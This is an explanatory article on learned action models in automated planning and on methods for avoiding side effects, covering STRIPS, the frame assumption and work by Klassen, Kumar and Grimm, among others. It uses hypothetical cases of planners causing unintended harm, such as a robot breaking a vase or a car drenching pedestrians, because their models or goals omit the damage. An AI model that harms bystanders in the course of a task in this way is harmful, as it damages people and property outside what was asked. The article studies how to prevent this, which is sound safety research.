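# Learned action models in planning and the avoidance of side effects

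## Action models, goals and side effects

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of actions before anyone carries them out. The program, called a planner, starts with a description of the current situation, a goal, and an *action model*, which specifies when each action can be taken and what it changes. Engineers have often written action models by hand, one task at a time, but programs can also learn them from records of past behaviour. The difference matters for safety because a plan can reach its goal and still do damage. Methods that search for less damaging plans use the action model to identify damage, so they cannot avoid any kind of damage that the model leaves out.

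### States, actions and plans

Classical planning represents the world at any moment as a *state*, which is a set of facts. A fact that can change, such as "the vase is broken", is a *fluent*. The state contains the fluents that are true, and any fluent missing from it counts as false. A *literal* is a fluent or its negation. The *vocabulary* of a model is the set of all its fluents, and it determines what the model can represent. Ten fluents allow 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 different states, and two situations that differ only in ways those fluents don't capture are the same state in the model.

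The usual format for actions comes from a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a problem solver for a robot that moves and pushes boxes. Each action has a name, a precondition, an *add list* of facts that become true and a *delete list* of facts to remove. The original program stored logical formulas and used a theorem prover to check the preconditions. Later researchers simplified this to sets of fluents and kept the name STRIPS for the simpler format.

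Parcel delivery makes a convenient illustration. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions*, use a grid of cells in which an agent moves, picks up packages and drops them. One could write the action drop(o, c), "drop object o in cell c", like this:

- Preconditions: the agent is in c; the agent holds o.
- Add list: o is in c.
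- Delete list: the agent holds o.

This action is *lifted*, meaning that its parameters o and c can stand for any package and any cell. Filling in a particular package and cell gives a concrete action that the agent can take.

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, a conference paper from 2022, give the format in exact terms. A planning problem consists of a vocabulary F, an initial state I, a set of actions A and a goal G. Taking action a in state s leads to the state

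$$\delta(s,a) = (s \setminus \mathrm{Del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{Add}(a) \quad \text{if } \mathrm{Pre}(a) \subseteq s,$$

and if some precondition is missing from s, the result is undefined. So the planner checks the preconditions, strikes out the deleted fluents and puts in the added ones. Say the agent stands in cell 7 with a parcel. The state contains "agent in 7" and "agent holds parcel", which are the two preconditions for dropping it there. The delete list removes the holding, the add list puts in "parcel in 7", and "agent in 7" stays because neither list mentions it.

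The goal, G, is also a set of fluents. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it solves the problem if the agent can take them in order and the final state contains every fluent in G, whatever else it contains. With ten fluents and a goal that names one of them, 512 of the 1,024 states satisfy the goal, and the goal does not distinguish between them. The choice between plans is usually made by cost. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025), a set of lecture slides for a planning textbook, gives each action a cost of 1 by default, in which case the lowest-cost plan is the one with the fewest actions.

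All this depends on strong simplifying assumptions, which Nau lists: a finite world that nobody else acts in, actions that always turn out the same way, and full knowledge of the current state. Most real environments violate these assumptions, and predictions then go wrong. Nau considers the errors acceptable as long as they are infrequent and have no severe consequences.

### The frame assumption

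Most actions leave most things unchanged, but this is awkward to express in logic. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose a red object is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. One can add a rule for each non-effect (moving preserves colour, painting preserves position), but a domain with M actions and N properties then needs almost M × N such rules, or close to 10,000 for 50 actions and 200 properties.

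Nilsson and Fikes had encountered this burden in Green's earlier system, which needed an explicit axiom stating that objects stay put when the robot moves. After every movement, that program might have to prove again that a given box was still where it had been. Nilsson and Fikes instead named only what an action affects and assumed that everything else stays the same. This is the *frame assumption*, and the next-state rule above incorporates it, since a fluent on neither of an action's lists is true afterwards exactly when it was true before.

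The convention saves a lot of writing, but it also gives omissions a meaning, which is easy to overlook. A STRIPS model treats a fact missing from an action's listed effects as unchanged, not as unknown. The format cannot mark an effect as uncertain, so if nobody has listed "vase broken" among the effects of driving through the hall, the model predicts that the vase will stay intact as firmly as it predicts the robot's new position.

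In the 1970 version, Nilsson and Fikes used the delete list both for facts that become false and for facts that are no longer certain, so deleting a fact could mean only that it was now unknown. This was no longer possible once absence from the state came to mean "false". For facts outside its vocabulary, the model contains no predictions.

Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* imagines a robot whose spare battery sits on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out to save the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. In STRIPS terms, if the lists for pulling out the wagon mention only the wagon and the battery, the frame assumption implies that the bomb stays in the room. Dennett's designers then build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans from its action descriptions. It has proved that the walls will keep their colour and is still deducing when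 the bomb goes off. The frame assumption lets a planner skip reasoning about the walls, but the planner will predict that the bomb moves only if the bomb is on the action's lists.

Even the premise that most things stay the same depends on the choice of fluents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jerry Fodor's invented term "fridgeon", which applies to every particle in the universe while Fodor's fridge is switched on. If being a fridgeon is a fluent, flipping the fridge's switch changes a fact about every particle. Nobody would put fridgeons in a planning model, but any measure of how much a plan changes also depends on which facts the model includes.

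### Learning an action model from data

Data-driven planning uses at least one component that comes from data. The 2022 workshop on data-driven planning at the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS) covered planning models that are at least partly learned, which are the focus of action model learning, as well as learned policies and other control knowledge for choosing actions. The call for its successor, ICAPS's *Workshop on Reliability In Planning and Learning* (2026), also covers planning models that large language models generate.

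The learner receives recordings of past runs, which may come from a different agent or from a human. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) writes a run as an alternating sequence of states and actions, s<sub>0</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>, ..., s<sub>n</sub>, and splits it into triples called *transitions*, each made up of a state, the action taken in it, and the resulting state. The learner returns an action model with preconditions and effects for every action. The paper writes the effects as one set of literals instead of two lists, so a plain fluent corresponds to an add-list entry and a negated fluent to a delete-list entry.

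If "agent holds parcel" is true before a recorded drop(parcel, 7) and false after it, and "parcel in 7" is false before and true after, then both changes are effects of the action. This inference relies on Juba and colleagues' assumptions that an action always has the same effects and that the learner observes and can identify every fluent in every state. They consider these assumptions reasonable for video games, or for warehouses with reliable sensors.

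Other learners need less information. According to *Towards Action Model Learning for Player Modeling* (2021), various methods can handle recordings in which the states are noisy or partly missing. In one of the settings that Gösgens and colleagues study, the learner observes no states, only sequences of actions that an agent successfully carried out. They build on SIFT, their earlier algorithm, which produces its own vocabulary by inventing candidate fluents and keeping those consistent with the sequences. One such candidate represents the agent's position. It is a fact about cell c that becomes true when a move ends in c and false when a move starts from c, and no other action changes it.

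Gösgens and colleagues state that the goals of a planning problem "play no role in learning", and a transition does not record which changes anyone wanted. The learned models are still mostly STRIPS models. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) observes that most existing methods learn models in which an action has the same effects whenever the agent takes it, and those effects involve only the objects among its parameters.

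### Side effects

The planning literature uses "side effect" more neutrally than everyday speech, where it usually means something unwelcome. Two papers from 2022 with overlapping authors define it in almost the same words. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen and colleagues, defines a side effect as "any change to the state, resulting from the execution of the plan", that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, a position paper by Klassen, McIlraith and Muise for that year's ICAPS workshop, defines it as "any change in the real world caused by the execution of the plan", with the same exception for what the goal prescribes.

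Under either definition, a side effect can be good, bad or irrelevant, and the same one can be good for some and bad for others. A robot that ends its task still holding the screwdriver may be better prepared for its next job, but everybody else who needs the screwdriver is worse off. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines a *negative* side effect more narrowly, as an undesired effect that occurs in addition to the intended ones. Its example is a self-driving car that drives through a puddle at full speed and drenches pedestrians, which is optimal under a model that minimizes travel time.

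The first wording has the advantage that a planner can compute with it. Klassen and colleagues define a *fluent side effect* by comparing the initial state with the state at the end of the plan. A fluent that was false at the start, is true at the end and does not appear in the goal is a side effect. If a fluent was true at the start and is false at the end, its negation is a side effect. Only these two states count, so a gate that the robot opens and closes again does not produce a side effect. Classical planning allows no other actors or outside events, so the plan causes every difference between the two states. In a real house, somebody else may have moved the chair, so a definition about the real world needs the word "caused".

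If the model is accurate and its vocabulary covers everything that can change, the two wordings pick out the same changes. They differ when the model is wrong. Suppose that driving through the hall breaks a vase, but the model's lists for this action omit that effect. The vase is then intact in the predicted final state, so a comparison of states shows no side effect. Under the second wording, the broken vase is still a side effect of the plan, whatever the model contains. Klassen and colleagues note that an inaccurate model can fail to predict a plan's side effects in the real world. A model may also contain an effect that never occurs, and the planner may then take a detour to avoid damage that would not have happened.

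Reading "state" as the true state of the world does not fix the first wording, because the planner has no access to that state in advance. It has only the model's next-state rule, so any side effects it computes are predictions. The second wording is more useful for learned models because it lets us ask whether those predictions were right. Klassen and colleagues chose it for this reason, following Saisubramanian and colleagues, who hold that no model of a complex real setting, handmade or learned, is ever complete.

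### A delivery with two routes

A small example illustrates these differences action by action. A robot has to deliver a parcel, and it ends where it began. Six fluents, all initially false, describe everything else of interest: delivered, gate-open, rug-muddy, vase-broken, shelf-toppled and doorway-blocked. The goal contains only delivered, so it is underspecified if its author also cares about the rug or the vase.

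The robot can go through the yard, which takes 4 actions, or through the hall, which takes 6. On the yard route it opens a gate and muddies a rug. The hall route includes a crossing action that breaks a vase, topples a shelf and blocks a doorway, all in one step. In the real house the fluents end up as follows:

| Fluent | At the start | After the yard route (4 actions) | After the hall route (6 actions) |
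|---|---|---|---|
| delivered | false | true | true |
| gate-open | false | true | false |
| rug-muddy | false | true | false |
| vase-broken | false | false | true |
| shelf-toppled | false | false | true |
| doorway-blocked | false | false | true |

An accurate add list for the crossing action would thus contain vase-broken, shelf-toppled and doorway-blocked. A planner works from an action model of the house rather than from this table, and the model may contain all or only some of these changes.

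## Why some learned models record more effects than a goal needs, and others fewer

Whether a model of that house includes the broken vase depends on how a person or program chose the model's effects. In their position paper, Klassen and colleagues expected that learned models would often describe more of the world than handmade ones, and they drew both a warning and a hope from this. The expectation is reasonable for learning methods designed to predict everything observed. Other methods are designed to produce models that make planning fast and reliable, which they do partly by leaving effects out.

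### The argument from 2022

Klassen and colleagues note that the same people usually wrote a planning problem's action model and its goal, which kept the two "in harmony". The goal described exactly which parts of the modelled state should change, and the actions might have only the effects that mattered for reaching it. For example, an engineer modelling parcel delivery would either leave out the vase in the hall or include it and require in the goal that it stay intact. The person who stated the goal therefore knew the model, but this didn't guarantee safety because the model could be wrong about the world.

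With a learned model, the person who states the goal may have had no part in making the model. Klassen and colleagues list six situations that can lead people to state underspecified goals:

1. The person does not realise that a side effect can happen. Someone who sends a robot across a room may not think of the vase in its way.
2. The person misunderstands what the model's fluents refer to, for example how small an object has to be for a learned fluent called "small" to apply.
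3. The person does not know which fluents exist, and so cannot write down everything they want.
4. The vocabulary has no fluent for the side effect, so no goal can rule it out directly.
5. The model wrongly shows the side effect as impossible, and the person relies on that.
6. The person expects the planner to fill in unstated wishes, such as not injuring anyone, the way another human would.

People who write a model by hand are somewhat less likely to overlook a side effect, misread a fluent or not know that a fluent exists, because they have to think about the room and invent the vocabulary. Learned models may also lead more people to expect common sense from planners, because they may bring planners to more untrained users. That expectation grows if software generates goals from instructions in ordinary language. If the model wrongly rules out a side effect, a better goal would not necessarily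 help, since a plan that avoids the damage in the model could still cause it in the world. Klassen and colleagues mostly set that situation aside.

An earlier paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), argues that a designer whose objective covers one task and ignores the rest of the environment "implicitly expresses indifference" to variables that it might be harmful to change. Klassen and colleagues add a reason to expect more such objectives in symbolic planning and suggest a possible remedy. If the model can represent a broken vase, software can detect that a plan would break one before anyone carries the plan out, even though the goal never mentions vases. According to their slides for the workshop talk, the software could then look for a plan that changes fewer fluents or ask a human which of the changes matter.

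So a rich learned model is both a threat and an opportunity. The threat requires only that people know little about the model they are using, which could happen with twenty fluents if nobody explained them. The opportunity requires the model to include the damage: the vocabulary must have a fluent for it, and the right action must list it as an effect. A learned model with few effects therefore brings the threat without the opportunity.

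The position paper does not measure how often people leave things out of their goals, with learned models or without. The side-effect methods it cites from the group's earlier work ran on handcrafted domains, in which the researchers had included the relevant fluents. Standard planning benchmarks, such as those of the International Planning Competition, could not expose the problem either, because they assume complete state descriptions and goals. Klassen and colleagues close by asking researchers to put more effort into learning "more effects of an action than just those relevant" to one objective, and they warn that safety methods will otherwise be inadequate on learned representations.

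### Learners that try to predict everything

The algorithm of Juba and colleagues adds to an action's effects every literal that the action changes in a recorded run. If the vocabulary has a fluent for broken vases and an action breaks one in a recorded run, the model will include the breakage, whatever goal the run served. The 2022 premise holds most plainly for this kind of learner, but only for effects that the vocabulary can express and that occurred in the recordings.

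Something similar is true of *world models*, the learned predictors, often neural networks, that many robots and software agents use instead of symbolic effects. *Segment to Focus* (2026) compares two world models that predict video frames on benchmarks with deliberately distracting backgrounds. One must reconstruct the entire frame, and it reproduces the moving background, camera shake and random colour changes in detail. The other is scored only on the part of the frame that a mask selects. It shows the agent sharply but blurs everything outside the mask, which would include a vase standing behind the agent.

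Some recent systems resemble the general-purpose models that Klassen and colleagues had in mind. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that simulates the environments of language-model agents by predicting the next state. But according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), which parts of the world a model covers, and how abstractly it describes them, can depend on what helps with predictions and decisions, so a model's broad purpose doesn't by itself determine what it contains.

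There is also a theoretical reason to expect richness from generality. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that succeeds at a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. Their proof reconstructs the model from the agent's behaviour. It presents the agent with goals of the form "achieve this or that", and the agent's choice gives information about which of the two is more likely to succeed. If a transition has true probability P, the error of the reconstructed probability is at most

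$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where n is the largest number of consecutive subgoals the agent can handle and δ measures how far its success rate falls short of the best possible one.

Relative to an event's probability, the bound is much looser for rare events than for common ones. With n = 50 and δ = 0.04, the error is at most about 0.10 for a transition that happens half the time. For a vase that breaks in one crossing out of a hundred, it is at most about 0.02, which is twice the probability itself, so the bound holds even for an agent that has learned nothing about the breakage. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may not need to learn some low-probability transitions. They also assume that the agent can get from every state to every other state. A vase that stays broken violates this assumption, so the theorem does not cover permanent damage. The theorem also applies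 only to agents with goals about all parts of the state, and a parcel robot doesn't have such goals.

A model learned without a goal may still be evaluated using one. *One Life to Learn* (2025) describes a symbolic world model learned from unguided exploration. To assess the model's usefulness for planning, the paper simulates two plans in each of three game scenarios and checks whether the model ranks them by final reward in the same order as the real environment. The model did so in all three scenarios. A model could pass this test even if it mispredicted every change that doesn't affect the reward.

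### Operators that "choose what to predict"

Kumar, McClinton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning Efficient Abstract Planning Models that Choose What to Predict* that many learned models contain too much. Their robots plan on two levels. The upper level searches through *operators*, which are lifted action descriptions with preconditions, add lists and delete lists. Each fact in these descriptions is an *atom*, such as Reachable(book7), which fills in a general *predicate*, such as Reachable(x). The lower level works out continuous details for the resulting action sequence, such as the angle of a grasp. It runs each step in an accurate simulator, and if the step doesn't bring about the predicted atoms, it tries other details or goes back to the upper level for another sequence. People supply the predicates, and the program learns the operators from demonstrations.

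One of the tasks is to collect books scattered around a living room and put them on a shelf. Whenever the robot drives up to a book, it also comes within reach of whatever else is lying there. In one recorded transition, it starts within reach of one book and a board game and ends within reach of two books, two board games and a video game. An operator that predicts this transition exactly has to mention all these objects, and it would apply in hardly any other living room. Kumar and colleagues' operator adds only Reachable for the book the robot is driving to and deletes Reachable for everything else.

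To decide which changes to keep, the program works backwards through a demonstration from its goal. The *necessary atoms* at the end of the plan are the goal G. At each earlier point, they are the preconditions of the next action, together with whatever was already necessary after that action and that the action does not itself bring about:

$$\alpha_n = G, \qquad \alpha_i = \mathrm{Pre}(a_{i+1}) \cup \left(\alpha_{i+1} \setminus \mathrm{Add}(a_{i+1})\right).$$

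An atom is necessary if it appears in the goal or a later precondition. When the program writes an operator for a new transition, it includes in the add list only changes that are observed and necessary.

The program looks for a set of operators Ω that minimizes

$$J(\Omega) = \left(1 - \mathrm{coverage}(\Omega)\right) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{complexity}(\Omega).$$

Coverage measures how much of the demonstrations the operators can reproduce, counting back from the goal, and complexity is the number of operators. The weight on complexity, λ, is so small that the program never reduces coverage to have fewer operators. J does not reward correct predictions that the plan doesn't need. The program starts with no operators, adds one wherever coverage stops, and then tries to delete unnecessary ones.

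Kumar and colleagues tested this in ten simulated environments, with up to 50 demonstrations each (10 for the four household tasks). The test problems had more objects and longer goals than the demonstrations. The baseline operator learners try to predict all observed changes. Cluster and Intersect creates a separate operator for every distinct set of effects. A variant of it can also express "delete this for all objects", and LOFT also searches for better preconditions. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved within the time limit in six of the environments.

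| Environment | Kumar and colleagues | Cluster and Intersect | Variant with "for all" deletes | LOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 98.8 | 99.0 | 93.4 | 0 |
| Cluttered Painting | 99.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Screws | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Locking Windows | 100 | 90 | 88 | 0 |
| Collecting Cans | 77 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sorting Books | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LOFT's result in Painting was due to limited data, since it reached 98.2% with 2,500 additional transitions. In Sorting Books, the variant with "for all" deletes ran out of memory during learning, at 192 gigabytes. The failures of Kumar and colleagues' own method in the last two environments come from runs in which the search for operators got stuck.

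The most informative comparison is between Painting and Cluttered Painting. The task is the same, but in the cluttered version the robot can be next to many objects at once, so its movements change many more atoms. Cluster and Intersect drops from 99% to 0%, while the operators with only necessary changes do as well as before. There are also fewer of these operators than Cluster and Intersect produces, with 13 against about 25 in Cluttered Painting and about 15 against 76 in Sorting Books.

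This is strong evidence that predicting every change takes many operators in this format, but weaker evidence about prediction in general. In Screws, a magnetic crane lifts all the screws near it, and a learner that needs a new operator for each distinct set of effects may need one for two screws, another for three, and so on. Cluster and Intersect learned almost 15 operators there, while Kumar and colleagues' method learned 4. A language that could express "every screw near the magnet is held" might describe all these cases at once, without leaving out any screws.

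### An atom that the prediction leaves out

In the STRIPS format, a fact missing from a predicted state is false. Kumar and colleagues' operators require only that every predicted atom be true in the real next state, so the truth of a missing atom is unknown. When the operator for driving to a book deletes Reachable for a nearby board game, the robot may still be able to reach the game. The deletion only withdraws the prediction, much as a deletion could in the 1970 version of STRIPS.

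The delivery example shows what remains after this procedure. Suppose the parcel is outside and the yard route consists of the four actions in the table below, each listed with only the preconditions it requires. Going out and coming back both require an open gate.

| Action | What it adds in the real house | Necessary atoms just after it | What stays on the add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gate | gate-open | robot inside, gate-open | gate-open |
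| Go out and collect the parcel | robot outside, robot holds parcel | robot outside, robot holds parcel, gate-open | robot outside, robot holds parcel |
| Come back in | robot inside, rug-muddy | robot inside, robot holds parcel | robot inside |
| Hand the parcel over | delivered | delivered | delivered |

The third column reads from the bottom up. The robot must be inside with the parcel to hand it over, so those two atoms are necessary just before that action. Coming back in makes "robot inside" true, so one step earlier that atom is no longer necessary, and the preconditions of coming back in take its place. The open gate is kept because the robot needs it, while the muddy rug is dropped because neither the goal nor any later action refers to it.

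On the hall route, no later action requires a broken vase, a toppled shelf or a blocked doorway, so all three disappear from the add list of the crossing action. Kumar and colleagues' rule for learning preconditions wouldn't normally put them back in the model. It collects atoms that were true every time the action began, which might include the broken vase, but discards those about objects that aren't among the action's parameters.

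The model now contains only one of the five side effects in the real house, the open gate, which anyone can close again. A planner that read the missing atoms as false would count one side effect for the yard route and none for the hall route. A planner that correctly read them as unknown would count between one and five for the yard and between zero and five for the hall, so it could not rank the two routes. The yard route actually has two side effects and the hall route has three.

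How the vocabulary expresses the damage matters. Instead of a fluent for "broken", it could have one for "intact", which is true at first and becomes false. Kumar and colleagues prune only the add lists. Their delete lists must remove every atom that was true before the action and false after it, because every atom the model predicts must be true. The model would therefore include a deletion when a vase stops being intact. But if the vase is not a parameter of the crossing action, the program can only delete "intact" for all objects at once, and the model would then stop predicting that anything in the house is intact. One could count these deletions, but most would correspond to no real damage.

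Kumar and colleagues' system can also get information from its simulator. If the simulator models breakage and the predicates include it, a program could simulate the finished plan and read the full state at the end. But the upper level would already have chosen the plans without regard to the vase, so the program might have to reject many of them before it found one that kept the vase intact.

### Vocabularies and routes selected for planning

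In that work, people still chose the predicates. *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2022) automates this choice. People supply only the predicates needed to state goals, such as On and OnTable for stacking blocks. The program generates 200 candidates from a small grammar and repeatedly adds the one that most reduces an estimate of planning time, until no candidate reduces it further. For stacking blocks, it finds predicates that amount to "the robot is holding this block", "nothing is on top of this block" and "the hand is empty". Each rules out plans that could never work, such as stacking a block that the robot hasn't picked up.

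The estimate includes a small penalty for complex predicates, mainly to exclude "neutral" ones, which neither help nor hurt planning. A predicate for broken vases is neutral unless the shards get in the robot's way. The learned vocabulary can still be larger than a handmade one. In an environment where a robot moves blocks onto targets along a line, the program invented counterparts of both handmade predicates and two more, one of which means that a target is free. Planning was 7.5 times faster than with the handmade set. The extra predicates describe more of the world than the engineers had thought necessary, but only parts that speed up the search.

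Silver and colleagues' experiments suggest that requiring accurate predictions doesn't prevent such gaps when the learner also chooses the vocabulary. For comparison, they tested a learner that picks predicates to minimize wrong predictions about the next abstract state. It consistently picked good predicates, but too few of them. In block stacking, the goal predicates plus "holding" already gave perfect predictions on the training data. A learner can therefore predict perfectly with a small vocabulary, which complicates the 2022 argument for rich vocabularies.

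*SkillWrapper* (2025), a more recent system, has a different trigger for new predicates. It prompts a large pretrained model to propose one only when the current action model cannot explain a newly observed transition. For instance, a robot tries to stack an object in two situations that are equally suitable according to the current predicates, but it succeeds in only one. The new predicate has to distinguish the two situations. If both attempts succeed and one of them also chips a plate, the current model may well explain both transitions, in which case the system would not seek a predicate for the chip.

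Learners can also save effort by omitting whole transitions. In *Autonomous Learning of Action Models for Planning* (2011), Mehta, Tadepalli and Fern call a model *adequate* for a class of goals if every transition in it is real and it allows a plan for one of those goals whenever the true environment does. In their example of a city map, a spanning tree (a set of streets that connects all the places of interest without loops) is enough to get from any of those places to any other. The narrower the class of goals, the more streets the map can leave out.

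This kind of gap has quite different consequences for side effects from Kumar and colleagues'. Each transition in the model records the complete state before and after, so it includes the broken vase if the vocabulary can express it. But a model needs only one route to be adequate, and Mehta and colleagues explicitly disregard the quality of plans. An adequate model of the house could therefore contain only the hall route. The planner would then predict all three kinds of damage but have no other route to choose.

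*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to language models. A *partial model* predicts the results of only some actions in some situations, or predicts only certain parts of the state. The system first filters out actions that are unlikely to achieve what the robot intends, such as grasping a block from across the room, and predicts results only for the rest. In tabletop robotics tasks, this left the search fewer options to consider and earned higher rewards than full world models did. In a block-stacking test, however, errors in the filter made the search fail even with a perfect simulator.

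### Models that preserve only value

Reinforcement learning has a precise theory of what a model may leave out. In this field, an agent receives numerical rewards and looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible over time. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. To compute values, a planner repeatedly applies the *Bellman update*. For a fixed action a that leads from s to s′, with r as the immediate reward and v as the current estimate of values, the update is

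$$r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s').$$

In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) call two models *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets identical results from either model, so it can use the simpler one.

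In the hall example, suppose that only the delivery earns a reward, that γ is 0.9, and that the state after the crossing has a value of 0.81 whether or not the vase is broken. The true model gives the crossing a value of 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. A model in which the vase cannot break gives the same number, so the two are value equivalent for the delivery, and a learner has no basis for choosing the true one. They stop being equivalent if we add a second function that equals 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it is broken, because the true model then gives 0 for the crossing and the false one gives 0.9.

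Grimm and colleagues prove that this happens generally. Adding a policy or function can shrink the set of equivalent models but never enlarge it. If all policies and functions are included, only the true model remains, or no model at all if the learner cannot represent the true one. Six fluents give 64 states, so if the policies cover every action, 64 linearly independent functions are enough to determine completely how the house works. A delivery task supplies far fewer functions. In this theory, asking for more effects than one objective needs means exactly that somebody must add functions, in this case ones that depend on the vase.

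The practical case for leaving things out is strong here too. Grimm and colleagues found that, on three small control tasks, their value-equivalent models led to better behaviour than models trained to make the observed transitions as likely as possible, especially when the models had little capacity. They also suggest that value equivalence explains the success of MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), the benefit is that these models can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task, which classical methods may spend effort modelling.

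*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) measured how an agent's success depends on which parts of the state its model gets wrong. In their grid world, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter for the task, such as the position of the key, and six don't, such as a colour and the positions of two wandering objects. Wang and colleagues added errors to a perfect model and controlled which numbers the errors affected. With two models whose total errors differed by 1%, the agent succeeded in 97% and 37% of attempts, because the first model was wrong about irrelevant numbers and the second about relevant ones. Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with success, while error on the relevant numbers had one of −0.84. Wang and colleagues also prove that errors in the irrelevant numbers don't harm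 the performance of a planner like theirs.

The reward determines what counts as relevant. Wang and colleagues weight each number by changing it alone and calculating how much the best achievable value changes, on average. If the person who wrote an underspecified goal cares about the vase but gives no reward for it, and the vase doesn't affect the delivery, its weight is zero. A model that is wrong about every vase in the house can still get a perfect score. In a second version of the grid world, the colour determines which of two goals is correct, and the other goal becomes a hazard. The ranking of the models reversed in this version, although their total errors were unchanged.

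### Relevance to the goal, or control by the agent

Dropping effects has advantages, including for safety. In Sorting Books, the learners that tried to predict everything solved no test problems, and a planner has to find plans before it can choose a careful one. Irrelevant detail can also make the important predictions worse. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) reports that world models trained on clean scenes plan badly when several similar-looking objects are moving, and that training on cluttered scenes did not reliably fix this. The paper's system uses a description of the task to select what to represent before it learns how things move, and it performs better in such scenes.

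All these methods measure relevance by the stated goal. If the goal leaves out the vase, so does the model, and the software meant to detect the omission lacks the information to do so. A model tailored to one goal is also hard to use for another. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, treats a world model as descriptive and a planner as normative, because the planner chooses actions to suit an objective. According to the survey, mixing the two makes failures harder to trace and prevents people from using one model with many planners.

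Klassen and colleagues did not ask for models of everything. A delivery robot, for example, does not need to predict the colours of the walls. Kumar and colleagues' procedure would keep the vase in the model if the goals of some demonstrations required it to be intact, and an additional function does the same for value equivalence. Both methods require someone to think of the vase beforehand, and people who state underspecified goals fail to do this.

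A filter that ignores goals might avoid this. In *Dueling World Models*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) want to remove motion that the agent doesn't control, such as a moving background. They average a model's predictions over all available actions and subtract that average from each prediction. This removes what the predictions have in common and leaves the differences between them. The method needs no reward and works on models that are already trained.

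For side effects, the difference between an action's predicted change and the average across actions seems a better criterion than relevance to a goal, because a side effect is by definition something the plan causes. Suppose one of four actions breaks the vase, so the predicted changes in "broken" are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average of 0.25 leaves 0.75 for the harmful action and −0.25 for the others. A curtain that moves in the wind whatever the robot does gets 0 for every action. So would damage that all the available actions cause equally. If a truck leaks oil whichever way it drives, and standing still is not an option, the leak also gets 0 for every action.

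## Methods that search for plans with few side effects

When an action model does list the broken vase among an action's effects, a planner can compare plans by the damage they would do. It still needs a definition of damage, because a goal that contains only "delivered" doesn't supply one. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen et al.) gives three definitions that work in any domain and shows how existing planners can minimize each. Researchers in reinforcement learning had already proposed related methods, most of which compare what an agent can still achieve after acting with what it could have achieved by doing nothing. All of these methods depend on the accuracy of the predictions they start from.

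### Changed fluents, blocked goals and blocked policies

The simplest measure is the number of fluent side effects, which are the unrequested changes between the first state and the last. A plan is *fluent-preserving* if no other plan for the same goal has fewer. In the delivery example, the yard route has 2 and the hall route has 3, so the yard route is fluent-preserving if there are no other routes.

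The measure is a cautious default for when nobody has told the planner which changes matter. It favors plans that leave the world as close as possible to its initial state. It counts a muddy rug and a broken vase equally, although someone who knows the house could give the vase a larger weight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had called a penalty on distance from the initial state very naive, since the agent would also resist changes made by nature or by other people. Klassen and colleagues reply that this matters less in classical planning, where only the plan changes the world.

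The other two measures are about what other agents can do afterwards. Several agents share an environment, and each has its own set of actions. First the acting agent carries out its whole plan, and then one agent, possibly the same one, gets a turn. The paper compares this to roommates who cook one after another in a shared kitchen. A plan has a *goal side effect* on an agent if that agent could have reached some goal with its own actions before the plan, but cannot reach it afterwards. The score of a plan π is

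$$\sum_{(\hat G,\, i)\,\in H} w(\hat G, i)\cdot \big[\,\text{agent } i \text{ cannot reach } \hat G \text{ after } \pi\,\big],$$

where H is a list of goals paired with the agents who might pursue them, w gives each pair a weight, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. With all weights at 1, the score is the number of blocked goals. If the weight of a pair is instead the probability that this agent will act next with this goal, then the plan with the lowest score is the one least likely to block whoever comes next.

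A *policy side effect* occurs when an agent's policy would have reached its goal before the plan was executed but no longer does afterward. The agent may still be able to reach the goal another way, but it has to replan. A plan that makes the goal unreachable blocks every policy for reaching it.

Earlier methods mostly checked whether the acting agent preserves its own abilities. A tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf can still use the tool, so these methods detect no side effect, even if nobody else in the house can reach the shelf.

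### A truck that leaks oil

The paper's main example is a grid with a robot truck, a beaver and a raccoon. The truck's goal is to reach a factory, but it leaves oil in every cell it touches, and the animals cannot enter those cells. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain.

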